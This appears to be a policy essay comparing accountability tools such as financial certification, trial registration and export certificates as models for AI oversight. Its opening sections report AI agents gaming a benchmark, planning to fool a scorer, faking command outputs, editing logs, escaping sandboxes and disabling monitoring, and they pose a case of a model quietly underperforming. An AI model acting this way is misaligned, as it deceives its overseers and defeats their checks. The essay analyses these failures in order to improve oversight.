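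In a shorter summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within four hours of the board's creation, the agents had found a general way to produce ExploitGym's answers without solving its problems. They then worried, mistakenly, that an automated scorer would fail them for cheating. In their written reasoning, agents most often justified the attack as a way to find out how the scoring was done, which would help them fool the scorer. The investigators corrected the earlier explanation of the motive by reading the agents' reasoning. No penalty would have corrected it, because nobody had lied about the motive.

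The investigators also found that some agents had interfered with the evidence. More than 96 transcripts contained faked command outputs, though the ones they saw were crude tests and easy to spot. Agents also tried to edit logs of their past actions, but the investigators did not see them change the original records behind the transcripts. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, a developer's knowledge of its models depends on records like these, and a more capable model might falsify them without anyone noticing.

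OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI had shut down the model mainly responsible, so the investigators could not run experiments on it. They took no payment from OpenAI and wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, the company had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

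OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Greenblatt explains that the investigators had not seen it before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their remit, though a reader could easily assume that METR had checked it. The investigators verified some facts about what the agents did and why, but readers still had to take OpenAI's word for most of its account of its safeguards and response.

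METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers do these investigations, or at least review them. An investigator could find omissions more easily by comparing a complete log with what the company had published, though the log would not include anything the company had failed to notice.

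### California's lawsuit

State officials began asking questions within two weeks of OpenAI's admission. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from the company (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, Alabama announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own on 30 September, and its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November.

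Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure sandboxes misled its customers and the public. Bonta also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. One of these was the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous, robust monitoring, according to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary of the complaint, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

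According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed roughly two-thirds of the incidents.

The figures may not count the same kind of event. The 80 could include many minor escapes that OpenAI thought too trivial to publish, and the law did not clearly require it to publish them, since SB 53's definition of a reportable incident excludes most harmless ones. A list with dates and consequences would settle this, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen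 messages to outsiders. By the state's account, official questioning produced a total that OpenAI had not published, but not the details behind it.

The total may also be too low, because a company can count only the incidents it has noticed. Bonta pointed out that OpenAI itself disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

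OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He called OpenAI's response to the attack "extensive and transparent", pointing to the technical and independent reports and to stronger safeguards. He said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. The statement Boone quotes does not address the gap between 80 and 27. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

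#### What California would have to prove

The state relies on two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California courts generally ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public and do not require proof that the company meant to deceive. Sincere ignorance is therefore a weaker defence than it would be against an accusation of lying.

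Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If staff missed the signs, the remedy is better monitoring, but if they understood them and the company kept promising constant oversight, the case is closer to deception. To decide which happened, the court would need to know what OpenAI said about its sandboxes after 26 May, and whether the people who said it had heard about the escapes. Internal messages could show this, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand them over.

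The nuisance claim concerns interference with rights that a community shares. California argues that inadequately secured experiments put everyone with an internet connection at risk. The claim does not require anyone to have made a false statement, so it could succeed even if OpenAI believed every assurance it gave.

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop them and remove the danger. Penalties and lost profits make a false assurance less attractive. The court orders are more useful against ignorance, because a judge could require OpenAI to monitor its experiments properly whether or not the company thought this worthwhile.

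### Failures that monitoring could miss

Better monitoring would have caught much of what happened in July, when agents sent thousands of messages and broke into servers. Other failures could be much harder to notice. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI research from November, which found that models become harder to supervise as they get more capable.

Suppose a developer asks a model to look for ways around a new safeguard, and the model gives up early without saying so. The failure would not look suspicious to a monitor, because the task is difficult. The developer could then report in good faith that a capable model had tried to defeat the safeguard and failed. Everyone who approved the report might believe it, and an auditor who checked only that the test had taken place would find nothing wrong. To discover the error, someone would have to give the model similar tasks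 under a different description and compare the results, or have a different model or a person attempt the same task.

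## Signed certification in financial disclosure

Executives who vouch for a company's accounts may not know what some of their staff have seen, as was the case with OpenAI's leaders in July. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each public company to personally certify its accounts.

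Under section 302 of the act, the two officers certify that they have read each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They also certify that they have set up controls to bring material information to their attention, recently evaluated those controls, and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. An officer who never asked questions could not honestly certify that evaluation, even if they knew of no false figure in the report.

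Section 906 requires a second certificate. An officer who knowingly signs a false one faces criminal penalties of up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if the offence is wilful.

### The layers behind a set of accounts

The signature is one of several safeguards. Suppose a sales manager records a $5 million sale that never happened, to meet a quarterly target.

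| Layer | How it could expose the fake sale | How the fake sale could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The accounting system rejects a sale with no shipping document | Staff collude, or an executive overrides the system |
| Executive certification | The finance chief makes managers sign for their own figures, and one refuses | The executives ordered the fraud, or nobody tells them |
| Outside audit | The auditor asks the supposed customer to confirm what it owes | The auditor tests other sales, or the customer is in on it |
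| Inspection of auditors | An inspector finds that the auditor never contacted the customer | Inspectors look at a different audit |
| Liability to investors | Shareholders sue when the share price falls | Nobody exposes the fraud in the first place |

Section 404 of the act connects the first three layers. Managers must report each year on whether the internal controls work, and at larger companies the outside auditor gives its own opinion on them. The inspectors, who work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board that the act created, visit the biggest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. They mainly review the auditors' work, often long after investors have relied on the accounts, so they do more to discourage careless audits than to catch a particular fraud.

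In practice, people outside these layers expose many frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection depended on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to receive a reward. Auditors may still be useful, because a list of exposed frauds leaves out any that they prevented or made the company correct before publication.

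### Did investors value the signature?

On 27 June 2002, shortly before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered the top two officers of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. For 688 of the companies, the deadline was 14 August. The order let researchers study certification separately from the other layers. If investors learned anything new from the signatures, share prices should have risen when officers signed and fallen when they did not.

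*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found neither reaction among the 688 companies. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Florida State University (2007). *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) reports that more than 95% of the companies certified on time, and that those that failed to certify were already bankrupt or had well-publicised accounting problems. Certification does little to help investors tell companies apart when nearly every company certifies.

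Other researchers did find a market reaction to the same order. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, report that certifying companies' shares rose on average, after adjusting for market movements. The gains were associated with being under investigation, recording revenue aggressively or using Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Hirtle studied 40 bank holding companies, all of which certified, and estimated a total gain of 0.85% to 1%. Only banks that signed at least five days before the deadline had a statistically significant gain on the day they signed, perhaps because the first few signatures reassured investors about the remaining banks.

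These studies reach different conclusions about the average company, but they suggest that a signature matters more where investors have doubts. Hirtle thinks certification mattered for banks because outsiders find it hard to value their loans and because banks can change their investments quickly. An AI developer is probably at least as hard to assess from outside. But Federal Reserve examiners also spot-check the figures banks report, so investors were not relying on the signature alone.

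Share prices also can't show whether executives prepared later accounts more carefully because they knew they would have to sign. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that certified their accounts voluntarily were less likely to inflate their income, and suggested that section 302 might therefore make other companies' accounts more credible. That does not follow, because companies with clean accounts have less to fear from signing. A voluntary signature may identify careful companies without making any company more careful, and a signature no longer identifies them once the law requires everyone to sign.

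### What lenders make of an audit

Private companies in the United States generally do not need audits, so lenders see both audited and unaudited accounts. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) compared borrowing costs across a large database of these companies. Those with audited accounts paid significantly less to borrow, and lenders gave audited figures more weight when setting the interest rate.

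Companies choose whether to hire an auditor, so safer borrowers might be more likely to hire one. Cassar, in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, points out that lenders to private companies also have other sources of information, which may limit how much they need auditors. For instance, a lender may know the owner or see the company's bank account.

Minnis has some evidence that the audited figures were better. Accounts include accruals, which record income and costs before or after the cash changes hands. When a company counts an unpaid invoice as income, it is in effect predicting that the customer will pay. Minnis found that accruals in audited accounts predicted future cash flows better. Well-run companies may both keep better books and hire auditors, but the result still gives lenders a sensible reason to trust audited figures more.

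Lenders do not always insist on audited financial statements. Lisowsky, Minnis and Sutherland (2017), in *Economic Growth and Financial Statement Verification*, found that banks collected fewer of them from construction companies during the building boom of the 2000s. Competition for borrowers may have discouraged banks from asking for audits, just when rapid growth made mistakes more likely.

### How much fraud stays hidden

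Even audited accounts can hide a good deal of fraud. Undetected frauds can't be counted directly, so *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates their number from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large listed American companies.

When Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Journalists also looked closely, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Dyck and colleagues counted only misconduct that started before the end of November 2001 and came to light over the following two years or so. Because this misconduct had already begun, the extra scrutiny could not have deterred it.

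Suppose the same share of companies, f, had misstated their accounts in both groups. If the scrutiny exposed every case among Andersen's former clients, the share caught in that group was f. Among other companies, which had an ordinary detection probability p, the share caught was pf. Dividing the second share by the first gives p:

p = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

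The published estimates imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%) had to correct past accounts for reasons other than clerical error. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection probability of about 34%.

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts | 168 | 34% |
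| Alleged fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues prefer an estimate of 33% for the probability of detection, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. This estimate combines the first two rows, which cover the misconduct that new auditors were most likely to find. If the scrutiny missed some cases even among former Andersen clients, the true probability is lower. Dyck and colleagues also estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit alleged securities fraud in an average year.

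The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies, and they showed no more signs of it on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. Between 2004 and 2006, when the extra scrutiny had presumably faded, the two groups' detection rates no longer differed significantly.

Some of these cases may not have been fraud. A company may correct its accounts after an honest mistake, and the lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court decided whether anyone had meant to deceive. The misconduct also began before Sarbanes-Oxley required executives to certify accounts, so the estimate does not measure how well the present system works. Dyck and colleagues calculate that the act would be worth its compliance costs, which they put at $19.9 billion a year, if it cut the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%, but they do not show that it had this effect.

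If the one-third estimate is about right, a company could expect to get away with most misstatements, even with an auditor, a regulator and shareholders' lawyers watching. By the earlier formula, the penalty would have to be twice the gain to deter misstatements.

### Loans without proof of income

In the 2000s, many American mortgage lenders did almost no checking. Borrowers could often get a low-documentation loan by stating their income, without providing payslips or tax forms. People in the industry called these "liar's loans".

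Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, examined all 721,767 loans that one large mortgage bank funded between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70% were low-documentation loans. By 2009, borrowers had fallen behind on 26% of the loans the bank had made since the start of 2004.

Jiang and colleagues could not observe the borrowers' true incomes, so they estimated them. They worked out how income varied with credit score, age, sex, ethnicity and local economic conditions among borrowers who had documented it, and used that relationship to predict the incomes of low-documentation borrowers. They left out the self-employed, who may choose such loans because their income is hard to document. On average, the remaining borrowers stated incomes 28.7% above the prediction, a difference of $1,830 a month. The median overstatement was 20%.

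The formula explained only about 7% of the variation in documented incomes, so it could not identify which borrowers lied. Its estimate of the average overstatement is more reliable, provided that low-documentation borrowers did not actually earn more than similar borrowers who supplied proof. That assumption seems reasonable, because well-paid employees could often get better terms by showing their payslips. A cruder comparison with average incomes in each neighbourhood suggested an overstatement of at least 16% to 19%.

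The repayment records are more convincing. Borrowers who had proved their income were less likely to fall behind if they earned more, but low-documentation borrowers were *more* likely to fall behind if they stated higher incomes. Jiang and colleagues split each stated income into the predicted amount and the excess. Borrowers with higher predicted incomes missed fewer payments, while among those who borrowed through brokers, those with a larger excess missed more. If the excess had been real income, it should have made the loans easier to repay.

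Low-documentation borrowers fell behind on payments more often than documented ones, by nearly 5 percentage points on loans the bank made directly and nearly 8 points on loans from independent brokers. Differences the bank could see, such as credit scores, explained little or none of this gap. Jiang and colleagues think false incomes may account for about half of it. The rest may reflect other things the bank did not check, such as large expenses. Because borrowers partly chose which kind of loan to take, the gap does not measure exactly how asking everyone for proof would have changed the rate of missed payments.

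Some borrowers did not state an income. On low-documentation loans from brokers, these borrowers were 6 percentage points more likely to fall behind. The bank lent to them even though Grossman's rational buyer would have assumed the worst about a missing income.

The bank also charged very little for the extra risk, adding only 0.08 to 0.30 percentage points to the interest rate on low-documentation loans. The low charge made some sense because the people best placed to ask for proof would bear little of the loss. The bank sold more than 85% of its loans to other investors, and brokers earned their money mainly from the number of loans they arranged.

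### Does signing make people honest?

A signature might also work by appealing to the signer's conscience. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In one experiment, 101 people solved number puzzles for money and reported their scores on a mock tax form. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. A field experiment with 13,488 car-insurance customers appeared to confirm the effect, and governments began to redesign forms.

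The effect did not replicate in larger tests. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six studies with 5,794 participants and found no benefit from signing first. One of the six closely repeated the puzzle experiment with 1,235 people. The team, which included all five people who wrote the 2012 paper, also found that the two groups in the insurance data differed before the experiment began. Cars in one group averaged 75,035 miles and cars in the other averaged 59,693. Random assignment should have made such a large difference almost impossible.

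The team published the data, and other researchers examined the files. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), a post by Uri, Joe and Leif on their research blog Data Colada, concludes that two different people separately faked data for two of the paper's three studies. In the puzzle experiment's spreadsheet, a few out-of-order rows showed an enormous effect in the predicted direction. A hidden file recording the order of Excel's calculations indicated that someone had moved several of these rows by hand from one experimental group to another. The journal has retracted the paper.

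The 2012 paper was also an attestation. Other academics cited it hundreds of times without access to its data, and the problem emerged only after a replication failed and the raw files became available.

Kristal and colleagues tested where people should sign, not whether signing is better than not signing. There is better evidence that some promises of honesty help. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played an online game in which they could make more money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect. Experts could not predict which wording would work best, so a regulator drafting a certificate would need to test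 its wording.

*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven experiments, also found that oaths helped, but only a little. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, 33% of future managers who took no oath told lies that benefited only themselves, and 79% told lies that benefited both sides. An oath reduced the selfish lies by 70% but had no significant effect on the mutually beneficial ones. An oath could therefore be less effective for an executive who exaggerates a product's safety, because the executive may think the exaggeration helps colleagues and shareholders, even though it does not benefit the people who rely on the claim.

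These oaths also came before people had a chance to lie, whereas an executive certifies accounts that other people have already prepared. Certifying at that point can't make the staff who produced the figures more honest. It may still make the executive ask them harder questions, especially when a false certification can lead to prison.

### What carries over to AI

Section 302's certificate about controls would transfer to AI fairly easily. A senior officer could certify that the tests listed in a system card took place, that the card does not omit known contrary results, and that reports of agents escaping their test environments reach the company's leaders. None of this requires agreement about how safe a model should be. Such a certificate would have given OpenAI's executives a reason to ask about the June alert. California's SB 53 does not require any officer to sign one.

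A certificate that a model is safe would be much weaker than one that accounts are accurate. Accountants have shared standards, including detailed rules on when a company may count a sale as income, so an auditor can tell a client that an entry is wrong. Frontier developers mostly set their own thresholds and choose their own tests. An executive could sign a statement that a model does not "significantly help" someone make a weapon, and a critic who disagreed would have no shared standard to cite.

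Accounts also use money as a common unit, so an auditor can add up errors from different parts of a company and compare the total with its profit to judge whether the errors are material. An AI safety assessor has no similar way to add a weakness in a model's cyber safeguards to a gap in its biology tests, or to say what fraction of the model's overall safety either represents.

Payments to a company also leave records outside it. If a company claims to have received $5 million, its bank should have a record of the deposit and the customer should have a record of the payment. Like the income that only the Danish taxpayers reported, most safety claims have no such record.

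Fake profits also become harder to hide over time, because the missing cash never arrives. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues could use missed payments to show that many stated incomes had been false. Later events often provide no such evidence about safety claims. A dangerous model that nobody happens to misuse can have the same clean record as a safe one, so a developer could overstate its safeguards for years without any evidence contradicting its certificates.

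## Advance registration of clinical trials

The weakness of drug trials, unlike that of company accounts, is that the people who collect the evidence choose how much of it to publish. Suppose a company tests a useless heart drug and tracks 20 outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. If each outcome independently has a 5% chance of looking like a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The company can then publish an article that reports only that outcome, with every figure correct, and readers won't know about the other 19.

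In advance registration, researchers enter a trial in a public registry before the first patient joins and name its *primary outcome*, the main measure by which they will judge whether the treatment works. On ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs, staff look for gaps and obvious errors but do not check the entry against the trial's own records. The registry dates each version of an entry and keeps the old ones, so researchers can't hide changes to their registered plans.

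Anyone can later compare a trial's registry entry with the published article, without access to the researchers' files. The comparison can't show whether the results are genuine, because a team that intends to invent patients can also register its trial.

### The rules

Several scandals built support for registration. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) recounts that in 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that some of their painkillers raised the risk of heart disease.

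The editors of leading medical journals responded by refusing to publish results from trials that began after 1 July 2005 unless the researchers had registered the trial before enrolling patients. Researchers need publications for their careers, so this was a serious threat, and editors could enforce it by asking for a registration number and checking the date.

Journals' requirement that trials be registered in advance did not reach every researcher. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, and reports that researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance. Half of the trials had 50 patients or fewer, and some may never have been intended for a journal that enforced the requirement.

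Congress added legal duties in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The sponsor of a covered trial must register it on ClinicalTrials.gov and post the results there within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome. The act exempts the earliest safety trials and lets sponsors delay posting results in some cases, such as when a product is awaiting its first approval.

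For years people disagreed about which trials the act covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017 tied the duty to specific fields in the registry, and the first results under it were due a year later.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 for breaking these rules. If the sponsor has not complied within 30 days of a formal notice, the FDA can add up to $10,000 a day until it does. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors* puts the daily maximum at $15,107 when adjusted for inflation, or about $5.5 million a year.

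### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%). Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

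Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large difference (p = 0.0005). But every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found some of the alternative explanations unconvincing. For example, a benefit would have been harder to show if the later trials had compared new drugs with effective rivals, but 64% of them used a placebo, much the same as the 60% before. Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline.

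Their best evidence comes from within the registered trials. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure *other* than the primary outcome. If they could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials could have reported a success, not far from the earlier 57%. Seven of the 30 earlier articles did not specify a primary outcome.

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before then, some as early as 1991. Many of them must have been well under way when researchers registered them. An entry made at that stage still exposes any later change of outcome, but it does not prove that the researchers chose the outcome before seeing any data.

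### Switched outcomes in leading journals

Journal editors are well placed to compare plans with reports, since they see each article before anyone can rely on it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether editors did this by checking the trials in five leading medical journals against what the researchers had declared in advance, and sent the journal a correction letter about each misreported trial.

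The project covered 67 trials published between October 2015 and January 2016. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the articles left out 354 declared outcomes and silently added 357 undeclared ones, about five of each per trial. Goldacre and colleagues judged that 58 of the 67 needed a correction.

All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard under which authors should report every outcome they declared and explain any changes. Even so, the journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days. At least one journal published every letter it received, and at least one published none. The editors' replies showed that many misunderstood what CONSORT required.

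These counts include secondary outcomes, so many of the switches would not have altered a trial's main conclusion. Researchers can also have good reasons to change a plan, for example if a measurement turns out to be unreliable. CONSORT allows such changes if the authors tell readers, but most of these authors had not.

COMPare found that researchers often switched outcomes even in trials with public plans. This can be reconciled with Kaplan and Irvin's explanation if registration works mainly where someone insists on it. The heart institute supported transparency early, and all its later trials clearly identified a primary outcome. The journals had adopted a similar standard but apparently did not check whether authors followed it.

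### A deadline without fines

A missed reporting deadline is even easier to spot than a switched outcome, because a computer can find it. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole registry in September 2019 and used the 2017 rule to identify 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018.

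Results missing from the registry are sometimes available elsewhere. In the California study, the registry held results for 46% of trials, but researchers had reported results somewhere, often in a journal, for 81% within five years. Sponsors of successful products can also post results late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that for studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, posting results took more than a year on average, though the law permits some delays.

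Much of the failure is probably neglect. Companies' odds of posting on time were about three times those of universities and similar sponsors, after DeVito and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the trials. US government sponsors, which have no share price to protect, did worst, posting 31.4% of results on time. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. That would make sense if universities mostly miss the deadline because they forget, while companies that miss it are more often doing so deliberately.

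DeVito and colleagues found no public record of any enforcement under the 2017 rule. They estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. This estimate is an upper limit because most of the money would have come from daily fines, which begin only after a formal notice.

#### What the FDA has done since

The FDA enforces the duty in stages. It first sends a pre-notice, a warning that gives the sponsor 30 days to comply. It may then issue a public notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it may seek fines. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 pre-notices between 2013 and spring 2026, but only eight notices. The earliest notice on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page dates from April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the act. In July 2026 the page listed no fines against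 the eight recipients.

*FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026. Duchesnay had tested a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents. In its March pre-notice, the FDA acknowledged that Duchesnay had entered results in the registry's system in June 2022, but the company had never completed the submission. The FDA took almost four years to send the pre-notice and about seven more months to send the notice.

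Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to do much more, asking for at least 250 pre-notices a year and fines for sponsors that ignored a formal notice. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed in its reply (FDA, 2024) to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried a less laborious method and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by the campaign group TranspariMED, explains that formal enforcement requires officials to search each trial's files to establish whether the act covers it, whereas an automated email leaves that check to sponsors. TranspariMED had suggested this approach and expected it to bring out hundreds of missing results. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University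 of Pennsylvania thought the agency should "just drop the hammer on this" and impose fines. TranspariMED's account, updated in November, still records no fines.

| Date and source | Due trials with results in the registry |
|---|---|
| September 2019, DeVito and colleagues | 63.8% |
| Spring 2026, FDA's internal analysis | 70.4% |
| Spring 2026, independent tracker cited by TranspariMED | 78.5% |

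The difference between the two recent figures is hard to explain, partly because nobody outside the FDA knows exactly which trials it counted. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency did not disclose the period covered or the mix of drug and device trials. Both figures are higher than in 2019, so reporting has probably improved without fines. Some of the increase could be late results, since trials overdue in 2019 have had years to report. Neither figure shows how many sponsors now report on time.

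Europe has had similar trouble. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, reports that sponsors post results within the legal time limit for 48% of trials. The European regulator announced new measures in July after 20 health groups urged it to act (Bruckner 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*).

### What outside checkers add

The public entries let outsiders track compliance. The Bennett Institute at Oxford, which runs *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, says on its website, "The FDA are not publicly tracking compliance. So we are, here." It updates its list of overdue trials about once a week and names each sponsor.

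Outsiders could not reliably tell which trials the act covered until the 2017 rule gave them criteria that they could write into a program. Earlier researchers had the same registry, but some of them counted trials whose sponsors had no duty to report. The act also makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a sponsor that enters the wrong completion date can't use the mistake as a defence.

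Goldacre (2015) argued for this kind of public audit in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, before the rule existed. Such an audit is cheap and can embarrass a university that cares about its reputation. But outside auditors can't fine anyone, and COMPare could not make journals print its letters. In the earlier formula, the chance of detecting a missed deadline is close to 100%, but a sponsor that expects no penalty may still not report.

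### Registering AI safety tests

An AI developer could register a similar plan for each new model, listing the dangerous-capability tests, how many times it would run each one, what tools the model would have, and what score would count as crossing a risk threshold. The number of runs matters because a developer could try five versions of a test and report only the lowest score, just as the heart researchers could choose which of 20 outcomes to report.

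Registration would also require a developer to explain why a system card omits a test that the plan lists. A plan for GPT-6 Astra that listed a loss-of-control assessment would have made the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project much simpler.

Safety frameworks already state some thresholds in advance, but developers keep these documents on their own websites, where they can replace them without notice. An independent registry would preserve each version. It would be most useful for precise thresholds, such as xAI's former limit of 50% on a test of dishonesty. Registering a vague promise would preserve its wording but still let the developer decide later what it meant.

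The timestamp would be weaker evidence than it is in medicine. A large drug trial takes years, so a plan filed before the first patient joins clearly predates the results. An AI developer can run a test in an afternoon and register the plan for it that evening. The timestamp would then show only that the developer filed the plan before publishing the system card, the same weakness as in the heart trials that researchers registered late. The developer could file the plan before training finishes, although it might already be able to guess the results from tests on unfinished versions of the model. Alternatively, an outside evaluator could run the listed tests on a model that it receives only after the developer has filed the plan.

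Some plans would be unsafe to publish, because they contain details about biological weapons or because a developer could train its model to pass tests it knew about. The developer could instead publish a cryptographic digest, a short code computed from the text, and reveal the plan later. Changing even one word of the plan would change the code. To stop a developer from filing several plans and revealing only the most flattering, the registry would have to link each digest to a particular model and require the developer to reveal every plan to someone.

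Medicine also had journal editors who could refuse to publish an unregistered trial. AI developers publish their own system cards, so a regulator or a large customer would have to enforce registration by disregarding results from unregistered tests. Even then, registration would cover only what a developer had planned to measure. It would have been little help in July, when OpenAI's agents did something that was not part of the test.

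## End-use certificates in export control

An *end-use certificate* is a buyer's signed statement of who will use an export-controlled item, where and for what. Governments have long asked arms buyers for these certificates, and American officials and manufacturers now rely on similar statements to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The buyer may no longer have the goods a month after signing, whereas researchers who register a clinical trial usually run it themselves.

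### The path of a certificate

Suppose a foreign cloud company orders 200 AI servers that need an American export licence. The company signs a statement that it will install them in its own data centre and rent computing time to local banks. The manufacturer submits this statement with its licence application to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs these controls. Officials screen the names against a watch list and may consult other departments. If they approve the application, the servers ship, and an American official may later visit to check whether they are where the buyer said they would be.

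Until an on-site check takes place, everyone relies on documents. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, the bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and completed 1,840 on-site checks in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 of those checks took place before shipment, roughly one for every 560 applications. The other 1,786 took place after shipment, so they could reveal a diversion but not prevent it.

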